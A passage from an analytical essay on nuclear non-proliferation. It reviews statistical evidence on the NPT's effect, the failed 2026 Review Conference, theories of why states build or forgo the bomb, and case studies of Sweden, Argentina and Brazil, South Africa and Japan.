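Political scientists have tried to measure the treaty's effect with statistics. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why this is difficult. One government may join gladly because it never wanted a bomb, while another may want one but join under pressure and then find inspection too great an obstacle. Both appear in the data as members without nuclear weapons, though the treaty restrained only the second. The second government also has a strong incentive to pretend it never wanted a bomb.

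Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most serious attempt to deal with this selection effect in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). For each country in each year, they estimated how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances. They then compared members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. Membership also made a state less likely to acquire the bomb.

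That is a large effect, but the estimate depends on the matching having captured how much each government wanted a bomb. CSIS's reviewer doubts that any statistical model can do this fully, because governments hide such wishes. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge the problem and calculate that any factor they failed to measure would have to be very influential to reverse the direction of their result, though a much less influential one could mean that the true effect is much smaller than their estimate.

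There are also few cases to study, and historians disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of countries can change the findings. Of the 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. According to the CSIS review, Fuhrmann and Lupu's own study is the most credible so far, but the true effect may be impossible to identify.

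Philipp Bleek found that signing the treaty had no effect on whether states started weapons programmes, but that members with programmes were less likely to finish them. This conflicts with Fuhrmann and Lupu's finding that members were also less likely to pursue weapons. If Bleek is right, the treaty does little to reduce demand for the bomb and more to make a programme harder to complete, as one would expect from inspection and the threat of penalties. But governments willing to sign may have been less determined from the start.

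This evidence and the dates of ratification support the view that the treaty had a real but moderate effect. It probably stopped some programmes and kept some governments from reconsidering, but a reduction to one-sixth is hard to believe because so many of the most capable states had already refrained from building weapons before they joined.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only by consensus. The eleventh conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without a final document, as the previous two had. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus because of plans for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine.

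Iran was the most visible obstacle this time. The draft included a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the American delegation insisted on keeping the statement and Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected that negotiators had dropped a passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided there was no consensus and never put the draft forward for adoption.

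By then negotiators had already removed a good deal to make agreement easier. The deletions listed in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) include a reference to Iran's breach of its obligations, an expression of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme, and a direct call on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. That treaty, which limited their long-range nuclear forces, had expired in February.

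Analysts disagree about whether Iran was the real problem. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the failure on deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and argues that these conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) points to several countries prepared to hinder progress and to the five nuclear-weapon states' reluctance to talk seriously about disarmament. Viet's account fits the Chatham House explanation better, because he mentioned difficulties with more than one part of the text. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

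Earlier failures do not support Viet's description of a third failure as "disastrous for this regime", if a disaster means more nuclear states. The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without an agreed final document. In the five years after the 1990 failure, South Africa, China and France joined the treaty and the members made it permanent. North Korea left less than three years after the successful 2000 conference. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in May that support for the treaty was still strong in principle, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*.

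Kaplow's finding about track records concerns violations rather than failed meetings, so it gives more reason to worry about Iran than about the conference. Inspectors have lost track of a large stock of highly enriched uranium in Iran, and two nuclear-armed states have bombed facilities under safeguards there. Other governments could conclude that treaty members can escape inspection, or that accepting inspection does not protect them from attack.

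Continued membership is not strong evidence that the treaty is healthy. A government that only wants the option of a bomb loses little by staying, and leaving would give its enemies three months' warning. Iran has threatened to withdraw for years. Researchers on Potter's project expected an Iranian withdrawal to have little effect on other countries, and they correctly forecast little proliferation over the following decade. But they were writing before 2010, when Japan and South Korea had fewer reasons to doubt American protection.

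When a conference fails, governments can still repair the system through other bodies. The IAEA's board, which can decide by majority vote, approved the Additional Protocol. But each government would have to accept any new inspection powers, and many that resent the unequal bargain have been reluctant to accept the existing ones.

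## Norms, prestige and domestic politics

Sweden, Canada and Japan had refrained from building nuclear weapons long before they ratified the NPT. American guarantees might explain Canada and Japan, but Sweden was neutral, and Argentina, Brazil and South Africa stopped their nuclear work without one. Explaining these decisions requires looking at politics inside each country and at norms, which are shared standards of acceptable conduct that affect choices independently of any penalty.

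### Sagan's three models

When Sagan (1996) wrote *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, most American policymakers and scholars thought it was obvious that a state builds the bomb when it faces a grave military threat that it cannot meet in any other way. He called this explanation the security model and added two others.

| Model | Why a state builds the bomb | Why it stops | Evidence that would favour this model |
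|---|---|---|---|
| Security | A rival threatens it, above all with nuclear weapons | The threat fades, or an ally offers protection | Programmes follow new threats closely, and the armed forces help to plan them |
| Domestic politics | Scientists, officers or politicians gain money, standing or votes | Their opponents win power | Work starts before the threat appears, and stops when the government changes |
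| Norms | Leaders see the bomb as the mark of a modern or great state | Possession comes to look disreputable | States under similar threats choose differently, and what earns prestige changes over time |

Sagan tested the domestic politics model on India. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a war. If the security model were right, India would have rushed to build its own bomb or looked hard for a nuclear protector, but it did neither. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed an arsenal, partly because of the cost, while Homi Bhabha, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for one and claimed he could deliver a bomb in 18 months. They compromised on preparations for a "peaceful" explosion. Bhabha's successor stopped the preparations, but after he died in 1971, the scientists who wanted a bomb won over Indira Gandhi.

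Gandhi decided on the 1974 test with a handful of advisers and scientists. Her defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the test, and her foreign minister 48 hours before. She was facing a recession, riots and a rail strike, and her support rose by a third in the month after the explosion. Sagan admits that nobody knows her motive, and her crackdown on the strikers may also have helped her in the polls. But a government responding to a military threat would normally have asked its generals what they needed.

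France is Sagan's main example of prestige. The French government began secret weapons research in December 1954, and the defence ministry agreed to pay for a prototype in May 1955, both before the Suez humiliation of 1956, to which writers often trace the French bomb. A French bomb might not have helped at Suez, since Britain had one and still had to withdraw. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, Norway and Sweden also faced the Soviet threat and had similar reasons to doubt American promises, but none built a bomb. Sagan concludes that French leaders, who had lost a war and were losing an empire, wanted the bomb mainly as proof that France was still a great power. The comparison with West Germany is not quite fair, because a German bomb would have alarmed Moscow far more than a French one.

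Sagan accepts that the security model explains more of the states that built the bomb than either of the other two models, but he thinks different models fit different countries. Jacques Hymans objects that this makes the small number of nuclear states even harder to explain. Most states capable of building the bomb have nuclear weapons somewhere in their region, would like more prestige, and have scientists who would enjoy the work. If any one of these were reason enough to build it, many more states would have done so.

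### Trade and the politics of staying in power

In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, Solingen (1994) argues that many governments had stronger reasons to keep their economies open than to build a bomb. She describes two coalitions that compete for power in states that might build one. One wants to open the economy, and typically includes exporters, big banks, the central bank and highly skilled workers. The other wants to protect it, and typically includes state employees, industries that compete with imports, and nationalist or radical religious movements. Some armed forces also join the second coalition. From the 1970s, a government that kept its nuclear intentions ambiguous risked losing foreign markets, loans and technology, which would hurt exporters and bankers much more than protected industries such as steel.

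Solingen thinks a liberalising government also has a domestic reason to avoid nuclear weapons. Large nuclear programmes give money and influence to the state enterprises and officers that it is trying to cut back. Such a government would therefore see little benefit in a bomb even if foreign threats stopped.

Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* compares nine cases in East Asia and the Middle East. Since the late 1960s, most East Asian governments that considered the bomb had given it up, with North Korea as the exception. In the Middle East, Iran, Iraq, Israel and Libya were all suspected of seeking nuclear weapons, and Egypt was the exception. Solingen attributes the difference to how governments kept power. East Asian leaders relied on exports and growth, while Middle Eastern leaders relied more on self-sufficiency and nationalism.

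Solingen limits the theory to states that made their choices after the first five nuclear powers, in a more connected world economy. Even among these states, it does not easily explain South Korea and Taiwan, which were both building export economies when they started weapons work. In *Author's Response*, she replies that their dependence on trade explains why they gave in to American pressure when other governments did not. That is a good explanation of why their programmes ended, but not of why they began. India fits the theory worse, because its government began opening the economy in 1991 and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

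### Proud and fearful leaders

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Hymans argues that most leaders never want the bomb enough to build it. He starts by counting the states that could build one. To be counted, a state needs, among other things, 200 megawatts of electrical capacity, domestic steel production, and scientists and engineers with three years' experience of running a reactor of any size. In *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, he says that only about one-fifth of these states had built nuclear weapons. That figure probably exaggerates how many states chose to hold back, because the count ignores how well each state could manage a weapons programme. Hymans's later work on badly run programmes suggests that some of the other states would have failed if they had tried.

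Hymans doubts that a leader can decide to build the bomb by weighing advantages and disadvantages, because the consequences are too numerous and nobody can predict them. In 1965 the political scientist Stephen Cohen, while doing research in India, listed 34 arguments about the bomb that he had found among the Indian elite. Many of them contradicted each other. For example, members of the elite disagreed about whether a bomb would deter an attack or invite one, and whether India would gain more prestige by building it or by abstaining.

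Most leaders in this position put the decision off. The exceptions, according to Hymans, are "oppositional nationalists", who believe that their nation is naturally at odds with an outside enemy and at least its equal. This belief makes them both afraid and proud, and the combination makes the bomb seem an absolute necessity. One of his examples is Atal Behari Vajpayee, the prime minister who ordered India's 1998 tests.

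Hymans identifies oppositional nationalists by scoring leaders' major speeches, so that he does not find them only among leaders who built bombs. He measures how much solidarity a leader expresses with important foreign powers and how highly the leader ranks his own nation against them. Oppositional nationalists score low on solidarity and high on status. In 30 years of speeches by Australian prime ministers, two men scored close to this profile, John Gorton and William McMahon. Gorton, who governed from 1968 to 1971, was the only one of the prime ministers studied who tried to get a bomb, and McMahon tried to stop him.

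The method picked out two men and was right about one, so it needs testing on more cases, although Hymans calls Gorton's score a striking success for it. Australia is still useful evidence that demand can change. *Isotopes and Identity* (Hymans 2000) describes how its governments supported the development and spread of the bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, then led the effort against it from the 1970s.

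### Norms against having and using the bomb

Sagan argues that the NPT changed how having a bomb affected a country's reputation. In the 1960s a nuclear test admitted a country to "the nuclear club". By the 1990s countries gained respectability by belonging to the treaty, and the states most often accused of wanting a bomb were Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Ukrainian politicians made use of this change in July 1990, when their parliament voted 355 to 4 for a declaration that included a promise to have no nuclear weapons. The promise was mainly meant to support Ukraine's claim to independence from Moscow. Those who later wanted to keep the Soviet warheads had to argue against a commitment their country had already made. Western threats of economic penalties also mattered a great deal, and Sagan thinks the norm made those threats easier to coordinate.

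Maria Rost Rublee, in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), distinguishes several ways a norm can affect a government. The government may come to believe that nuclear weapons are wrong or useless. It may still want them but conform because it values other governments' approval. Or it may follow the example of a state it admires. Only a government whose beliefs have changed has lost its demand for the bomb. One that conforms for approval is protecting its reputation, and might reconsider if other states stopped disapproving.

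Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) asks why the United States did not use nuclear weapons after 1945, even in wars against countries that had none. She argues that fear of retaliation and doubts about the weapons' military value explain only part of this restraint, and that American officials increasingly saw using them as illegitimate. If she is right, this norm makes a bomb worth less to a state that hopes to use it on a battlefield or to bully a neighbour. The bomb keeps more of its value for a government that wants it only as a last defence against destruction.

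The norm against using nuclear weapons also conflicts with security guarantees, one of the main tools for reducing demand. American guarantees have included the threat to use nuclear weapons first if an ally is losing a conventional war. The guarantee may reassure the ally, but Sagan worries that other governments also learn from it that great powers make nuclear threats.

Hymans also argues that if the norm restrained every government that cares about its reputation, recent nuclear states should all be outcasts. But India and Pakistan were not outcasts, and elected leaders decided to conduct their 1998 tests.

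Realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by threats and power, would go further and say that only secure states let norms guide them. Canada and Japan could disapprove of the bomb because American forces protected them, and many smaller countries had no enemy worth deterring. On this view, these states adopted their principles after they were secure, when doing so required no sacrifice.

Solingen replies that several countries had enemies and no guarantee but still have no bomb, including Chile, Egypt, Jordan, Singapore and Vietnam. Some of these cases are weak evidence, because Jordan and Singapore would have struggled to build a bomb and Vietnam had Soviet support for part of the period. Better evidence comes from capable states where threats and nuclear policy changed at different times. India exploded its first device ten years after China's first test and less than three years after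 defeating its other rival, Pakistan, in war. Lavoy dates secret Indian weapons work to before 1963, which makes it still harder to treat the programme as a response to China's bomb. Argentina moved away from the bomb after losing a war to nuclear-armed Britain in 1982.

This contradicts the claim that threats alone determine whether a state builds nuclear weapons. It does not establish that norms were the other cause, because India's timing fits domestic politics better than norms.

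### Doubts about the bomb's usefulness

The political scientist John Mueller thinks both sides overrate the weapon. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argued that the memory of the Second World War and general contentment with the postwar order would have kept the great powers at peace without nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he extended the argument to proliferation, arguing that most governments concluded a bomb would cost a lot and do little for them. If he is right, a taboo isn't needed to explain why they went without one.

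Mueller's argument that nuclear weapons are largely irrelevant has some merit. British nuclear weapons did not stop Argentina from invading the Falkland Islands, and it is hard to say what Canada or Italy would have done with a small arsenal. But governments act on what they believe, and many plainly believed the bomb was useful. West German leaders worried for years about whether the United States would use nuclear weapons on their behalf, which suggests they did not consider the weapons irrelevant. Hymans notes that Mueller accepts that most people think nuclear weapons transformed international politics. Mueller's argument also fits Israel, Pakistan and North Korea poorly, because their leaders feared for the survival of the state or of their own rule and had few other ways to protect it.

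Mueller's explanation implies that military officers should lose interest in a bomb once they work out which other weapons they would have to give up for it. A taboo does not imply this, because officers have no special reason to be squeamish.

### Sweden

That roughly describes what happened in the Swedish armed forces. Sweden's defence research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, soon after Hiroshima, and in 1954 the supreme commander publicly asked for them. Swedish officers wanted battlefield weapons that could break up a Soviet invasion. Prime Minister Tage Erlander was at first inclined to agree.

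Opposition within his own party stopped Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, from building a bomb. The Social Democrats were badly split, and from 1956 their women's federation campaigned openly against it. In 1958 the government refused to approve a weapons programme but allowed research into protection against nuclear attack. Scientists interpreted "protection" broadly and continued much of the design work. The compromise let Erlander keep his party together and still have the option of building a bomb later.

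While the government waited, public support for a Swedish bomb fell from about 40 per cent in 1957 to less than 20 per cent by the mid-1960s. The armed forces also became less keen, since a bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and ended its remaining weapons research over the next few years.

The domestic politics model explains the sequence best, even though the kinds of scientists and officers Sagan describes were present in Sweden and lost. He concedes that nobody has a good theory of when such groups win, and the Swedish case shows why one is needed. Mueller's argument explains why the officers changed their minds. Norms probably affected the voters and certainly suited the government, which by the 1960s was campaigning for disarmament abroad and would have looked foolish building a bomb at home. Solingen's theory, which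 she did not design for this period, helps little because Sweden depended heavily on trade both in 1954, when its commanders wanted a bomb, and in 1968, when it renounced one.

The security model explains Sweden's decision less well, because Sweden was just as close to the Soviet Union in 1968 as in 1954. A realist could answer that Sweden's neutrality was partly for show. Its officers quietly prepared to cooperate with NATO countries, and from 1960 American policy was to be ready to help if the Soviet Union attacked. It is uncertain how far Swedish politicians relied on that help, and such reliance would not explain why the decisive arguments took place inside the Social Democratic party. The practical obstacles to making plutonium, described earlier, also made waiting easier.

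### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were rivals with large nuclear industries, and both had military governments for much of the 1970s. Neither wanted foreigners to inspect what it had built. Both stayed out of the NPT and declined to complete the steps that would have bound them to Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone. In those years both began work on technology that could have led to a bomb.

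Argentina and Brazil drew closer over a decade. In 1979 they settled a long dispute over hydroelectric dams, and in 1980 their military governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983, after its defeat in the Falklands, and Brazil followed in 1985. Their presidents then visited each other's secret enrichment plants. In 1990 President Fernando Collor publicly closed a shaft that the Brazilian military had dug for nuclear tests, and that November he and President Carlos Menem of Argentina jointly renounced nuclear explosives. The two countries set up their joint inspection agency in 1991.

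How much this explains depends on whether either country had wanted a bomb. Hymans thinks that Argentina never did. Its junta regarded the bomb as a "strategic absurdity", and in an article for Smith College he says that the secret enrichment plant was for submarine fuel. Argentine leaders were proud but not afraid, because they did not see the rivalry with Brazil as a fight to the death. *Argentina and the Bomb* (2000) makes the opposite case, in a letter replying to Julio Carasales, an Argentine ambassador who had argued that his country always kept to peaceful uses. There was no decree ordering a bomb, but that is poor evidence that nobody was working towards one.

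Brazil's case is less clear. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, found that some officers wanted a weapons programme eventually but never prevailed. From the 1970s onwards, the navy won the struggle for money and authority, and it argued for nuclear-powered submarines and against a bomb. Sagan describes the same kind of bureaucratic self-interest, but in Brazil it worked against the weapon.

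Realists argue that Argentina and Brazil did not need the bomb because they had not fought each other since 1828. That makes it hard to explain why they spent billions on secret nuclear plants. Sagan adds that losing a war to Britain should have made Argentina keener on a bomb, but it did not. Following Solingen, he credits the new civilian governments and the exporters and bankers who supported them. Solingen points out that budget cuts in the 1980s and 1990s hit the nuclear industry hard.

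Solingen's theory fits the later stage of nuclear cooperation between Argentina and Brazil much better than its beginning. Menem and Collor were both cutting back the state and opening the economy when they made their joint declaration in 1990. The military governments that began the cooperation ten years earlier did not rely on a coalition that supported such reforms, and the settlement of the dispute over the dams is the more obvious reason for their change of attitude. The treaty norm explains very little, since both countries went on rejecting the NPT as unfair for years after they had turned away from nuclear weapons. They attached prestige to mastering nuclear technology, and they could keep that prestige without building a bomb.

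### South Africa

When President F. W. de Klerk revealed in March 1993 that South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, his explanation fit the security model. He said South Africa had needed a deterrent because the Soviet Union was expanding in southern Africa, Cuban troops had begun arriving in Angola in 1975, and no ally would come to its aid. By the end of the 1980s, he said, a ceasefire in Angola, an agreement on Namibia's independence and the end of the Cold War had removed the need.

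The dates do not support his account of the beginning. According to Sagan, the minister of mines authorised preliminary research in 1971. Scientists secretly tested a scale model without nuclear material in May 1974, and Prime Minister John Vorster approved a small number of devices and a test site later that year. The Cuban forces did not intervene until October 1975. South African scientists say they first meant the explosives for mining, and the first device was too big for an aircraft to carry. The military's engineering organisation took over only in 1978. It then needed a use for the bombs, and planned to reveal or test one in a crisis to try to frighten the United States into helping.

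Ogilvie-White (1996), in *Is There a Theory of Nuclear Proliferation?*, finds South Africa's nuclear plan hard to explain as strategy. The country's neighbours had no nuclear weapons, it could not strike the Soviet Union, and using a bomb close to home would have endangered South Africans. She adds that South Africa was isolated because of apartheid, so much of its insecurity came from its own politics.

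De Klerk took office in September 1989 and at once asked for a report on dismantling the six weapons. Sagan stresses that this was two months before the Berlin Wall fell, but the 1988 agreements on Angola and Namibia mattered more to South Africa than Berlin did. His better evidence is that the government took the weapons apart before inviting inspectors, and burned the programme's records before telling anyone that it had existed. A government that no longer felt threatened could have let the IAEA watch, but de Klerk's was preparing to negotiate with the African National Congress, the main movement against apartheid, and apparently did not want it to inherit a bomb.

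South Africa's programme seems to have started for domestic reasons, acquired a security purpose once Cuban troops arrived in Angola, and ended as both the threat and the apartheid regime were disappearing. De Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation, which fits Solingen's argument about foreign markets. Norms did little to restrain South Africa while it was building the weapons, but they may have made disarmament more attractive at the end, because joining the NPT had become one way for a formerly isolated state to gain respectability.

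### Japan

Japan was able to build nuclear weapons, but every other proposed cause of restraint was present. Memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the public hostile to nuclear weapons, and a 1955 law limited nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. The United States promised to protect Japan. Japan was also one of the world's largest exporters, and no leader of the type Hymans describes held power.

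Japanese leaders still considered whether to build nuclear weapons. After the Chinese test in 1964, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told American officials privately that Japan ought to have nuclear weapons too. President Johnson renewed the American security guarantee in January 1965. In December 1967 Sato announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. An unofficial study for his government then concluded that Japan could build a bomb but would alarm its neighbours, divide its public and gain little security. Japan signed the NPT in 1970.

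Sato's first reaction and the effect of Johnson's reassurance both fit the security model. But Solingen points out that Japan took its critical decisions in the 1970s, when trust in the alliance was at its lowest. President Nixon and other American officials were signalling that they would tolerate a Japanese bomb, and might even welcome one. If the guarantee had been the only restraint, Japan would have had reason to reconsider then. She thinks it did not mainly because of its ruling party's strategy since the 1950s, which was to leave defence largely to the United States and concentrate on economic growth. She calls the outcome "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each pushing Japan the same way.

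North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 put some pressure on this arrangement. Some Japanese politicians wanted at least to discuss a bomb, but Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, a conservative, shut the discussion down after criticism from his own party, its coalition partner and the opposition. After several more North Korean tests, East Asia Forum's *What explains nuclear choices in East Asia* (2017) reported that the chain of new programmes many people had predicted still had not begun.

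A realist can fairly answer that American troops stayed in Japan throughout. Public hostility to nuclear weapons, dependence on trade and the American guarantee have all lasted for decades, so Japan's history cannot show which of them were necessary to keep it from building a bomb. The doubts about American protection in 2026 come closer to a test, because the guarantee has weakened while Japanese voters still oppose a bomb.

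## How much supply and demand each explain

Japan had so many reasons not to build nuclear weapons that its history alone can't show how much each one mattered. Comparing many countries might show this, because some had the industry to build the weapons but little motive, some had the motive but no industry, and a few had both. A simple account of what a government weighs when deciding whether to build them makes the comparison easier.

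### A decision rule

A state builds a bomb when the benefit its leaders see in having one is greater than the cost of building it plus the penalties they expect. Let B be the benefit, allowing for the chance that the programme fails. Let C be the cost, q the chance of being caught and punished, and L what the punishment would take away. The state builds if:

B > C + q × L

Debs and Monteiro use a similar rule but count only security as a benefit. Their book opens with remarks by two politicians who reasoned this way. A Brazilian navy minister said that building a bomb in Brazil "would be stupid" because the country faced no threats. For him B was close to zero, so the cost hardly mattered. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, said in 1974 that his country would not risk its economy on a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional weapons. Pakistan had already started its programme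 in 1972, so he was probably bargaining for arms, but he still argued as if other weapons could reduce the bomb's value.

Suppose a government values a bomb at 8, the programme would cost 5, and there is an even chance of a punishment worth 4. The cost and expected punishment total 7, so the government builds. It would not build if export controls raised the cost to 7, an ally's promise lowered the benefit to 6, or better inspection made the punishment certain. In all three cases, an outside observer would see a state without a bomb.

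This is also why writers can credit the effect of a higher cost to either supply or demand. Suppose export controls raise the cost from 5 to 7 and the government stops. A supply-side writer will say that the controls stopped it, and a demand-side writer will answer that a government that valued the bomb at 10 would have gone ahead. Both are right, because the decision depends on the bomb's value to the government relative to its cost. Isolating the effect of one term in the rule requires a case in which only that term changed, and such cases are rare.

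Most of the mechanisms that researchers have proposed change more than one term. A dash in the table means little direct effect.

| Mechanism | Benefit | Cost of building | Expected penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | – | Higher | – |
| Help from another state | – | Lower | – |
| Civilian power programme | Perhaps higher, if it creates a nuclear lobby | Lower | Higher |
| Security guarantee | Lower | – | Higher if the ally threatens to leave; lower if it deters an attack |
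| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Lower, if rivals also abstain | – | Higher |
| Norm against the bomb | Lower, if leaders believe in it | – | Higher, if other governments disapprove |
| Attack on facilities | Sometimes higher afterwards | Higher | Higher |

A single label for a nuclear power programme can be misleading because the programme has opposing effects. It gives a state more technical capacity, but Miller argues that it also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more painful. A study that tests only whether reactors make states more likely to build weapons will measure the net effect, which could be close to zero even if the opposing effects are both large.

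### McNamara's table of motives

The table that McNamara gave Kennedy in 1963 estimated both how soon each country could test a bomb and how much it wanted one. Lavoy reprints it. France had already tested, and the other 18 countries fall into these groups:

| Time from a decision to a first test | Motive high, or moderate to high | Motive moderate | Motive low or very low | Motive unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
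| Up to 6 years | China (built), Israel (built) | West Germany | Canada, India (built), Italy, Japan | Sweden |
| Over 10 years | Egypt | – | Brazil | – |
| Unclear | – | – | Australia, Belgium, Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland | – |
| Soviet Union prohibits | – | – | – | Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Poland |

Ability alone poorly predicts which countries built nuclear weapons. Eight countries could have tested a bomb within six years of deciding to, and three of them built one: China, India and Israel. Those three were not consistently closer to a test than the other five. Canada, at one to two years, was closer than any country except China. Sweden had the same estimate as Israel, and West Germany had the same estimate as India.

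Motive explains the outcomes better. Of the eight countries able to build the bomb, both of those with a strong motive built it, and only one of the other six did. If motive had made no difference and three of the eight were going to build it anyway, both countries with a strong motive would have been among the three about one time in nine. This suggests that motive mattered, but eight cases are too few to provide much stronger evidence.

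Egypt is the only country on the list that officials thought wanted nuclear weapons but was far from able to build them. Nasser asked for finished weapons and could not get them, but Egypt might have failed even with a generous supplier. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan 2010) describes an Egyptian weapons programme that Nasser started and then left short of money and attention. Its head was an ally of Nasser's main rival, Abdel Hakim Amer, and a former officer said the leadership had not wanted to "create heroes".

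McNamara's table lists the motives of both India and Japan as dependent on China, so the Chinese test of October 1964 came close to being an experiment. According to Lavoy, the CIA told the American military chiefs in July 1963 that a Chinese explosion would put India under strong domestic pressure to start a weapons programme, particularly once Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru was gone. Nehru died in May 1964, and his successor authorised work on a nuclear explosive within months of the Chinese test. Japan, unlike India, had an American guarantee, and Sato gave up the idea of a bomb after the United States renewed it.

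The contrast is good evidence that protection reduces demand, though Japan and India also differed in other ways. Japanese voters strongly opposed nuclear weapons, while India's atomic energy chief lobbied for them. India had also begun its secret work well before 1963, so its motive was probably never as weak as McNamara thought.

A more general weakness of his ratings is that officials may have inferred motive from behaviour. They knew that China was already building a bomb, and may have rated its motive "high" for that reason. The ratings also include the effect of American policy. Italy's motive may have been low because the United States protected it, and might have been higher without that guarantee. The table therefore shows that several able countries did not want the bomb enough to build it, but not why.

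The table also covers only one moment. Officials rated Australia's motive as low, but five years later John Gorton became prime minister and tried to get a bomb. A bigger gap is that the table has no row for South Africa, which Lavoy names as one of eight likely nuclear states and which went on to build six bombs. The table therefore doesn't show whether officials saw a motive there.

In 1977 a team led by the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter drew up another list, which Sagan summarises. They used a stricter test of ability, based on how close each country was to having fissile material. Nine countries without nuclear weapons had full access to it and could have tested a bomb within about a year: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa, Sweden, Taiwan and West Germany. Of these, only South Africa built one. Fifteen more countries had a reactor and needed about four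 years. One of them, Israel, already had the bomb, and of the other fourteen only Pakistan acquired it. The team thought every other non-nuclear country would need at least six years, and of these only North Korea went on to build a bomb.

Ability clearly mattered. Among the countries closest to being able to build a bomb, one in nine built one, compared with one in fourteen in the next group and fewer than one in a hundred in the furthest group. But eight of the nine closest countries still did not build one, and Taiwan is the only one of those eight where American pressure visibly ended a weapons effort after 1977.

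### Where states dropped out

Another way to separate the explanations is to look at how far governments went before they stopped. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts about 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Sixteen launched a programme, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Of the 21 that never got the bomb, 15 stopped before launching a programme.

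A government that stops this early has usually not reached the hardest engineering, which suggests that demand was weak. But it may have stopped because of obstacles it expected later. In an early study, its planners may conclude that plutonium would cost too much, as Swedish planners did, or that an enemy would bomb the reactor before it was finished. Debs and Monteiro stress that the threat of attack can deter a government even if nobody makes it openly.

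Bleek's figures imply that about 160 of 192 countries never seriously considered building a bomb. The total comes from the data on technical capacity in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, which is one of the two most widely used statistical studies of the subject. Many of the 160 had neither the industry to build a bomb nor an enemy to use it on, so it makes little sense to ask whether supply or demand restrained them.

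Other researchers count weapons programmes differently. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, list 21 countries with programmes between 1941 and 2002. Ten of them have now had the bomb, a success rate of 48 per cent, compared with 63 per cent on Bleek's count. Debs and Monteiro count more than two dozen countries with a military nuclear programme. An earlier list cited by Jo and Gartzke is longer still, and includes Austria, Norway and the Netherlands among the countries that tried and gave up.

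The disagreements affect some of the most important cases:

| Country | Jo and Gartzke's coding | A different reading |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | No programme, because it never obtained a large reactor | Sagan: a programme that Nasser neglected |
| Australia | No programme, because the work it joined was Britain's | Hymans: Gorton tried to get a bomb |
| Sweden | Programme from 1946 to 1969 | Miller: considered a bomb but never pursued one |
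| Iraq | Programme from 1973 | Braut-Hegghammer: no real programme before the 1981 raid |
| Argentina | Programme from 1976 to 1990 | Hymans: never wanted a bomb |
| India | Nuclear-armed from 1988 | Others date its bomb to the 1974 explosion |

Some of these coding decisions bias the data towards one explanation. Jo and Gartzke leave out Egypt, whose government wanted the bomb, because it could not get a reactor. If they excluded many such states, their data would understate how much supply mattered among states with programmes.

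Their method for secret programmes has the opposite effect, because it makes a country with more nuclear industry more likely to count as having a weapons programme, whatever its leaders wanted. For states that openly declared nuclear weapons, they use the year the top leader authorised the work. For the others, they generally use the year nuclear activity rose noticeably, which can mean buying a power reactor or building a reprocessing plant. Iran's programme therefore starts in 1974, when the country founded an atomic energy organisation and signed a ten-year fuel contract with the United States.

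Some governments also don't fit a simple yes or no. Sagan borrows the term "nuclear ambivalence" for leaders who are undecided, or who disagree with each other, about why they are building a reactor. Bleek is more open about this problem than most, publishing plausible alternatives to his own codings and noting where other scholars differ.

### What the statistical studies found

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, made the first of the two standard datasets, which records when each country explored, pursued and acquired nuclear weapons. Like Kroenig, they used hazard models to estimate what moved countries from one stage to the next. They checked the results with a second method, which estimates the chance of a country being at each stage. Proliferation was strongly associated with economic development and outside threats. It was also more common in countries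 with no great-power guarantee and little foreign trade.

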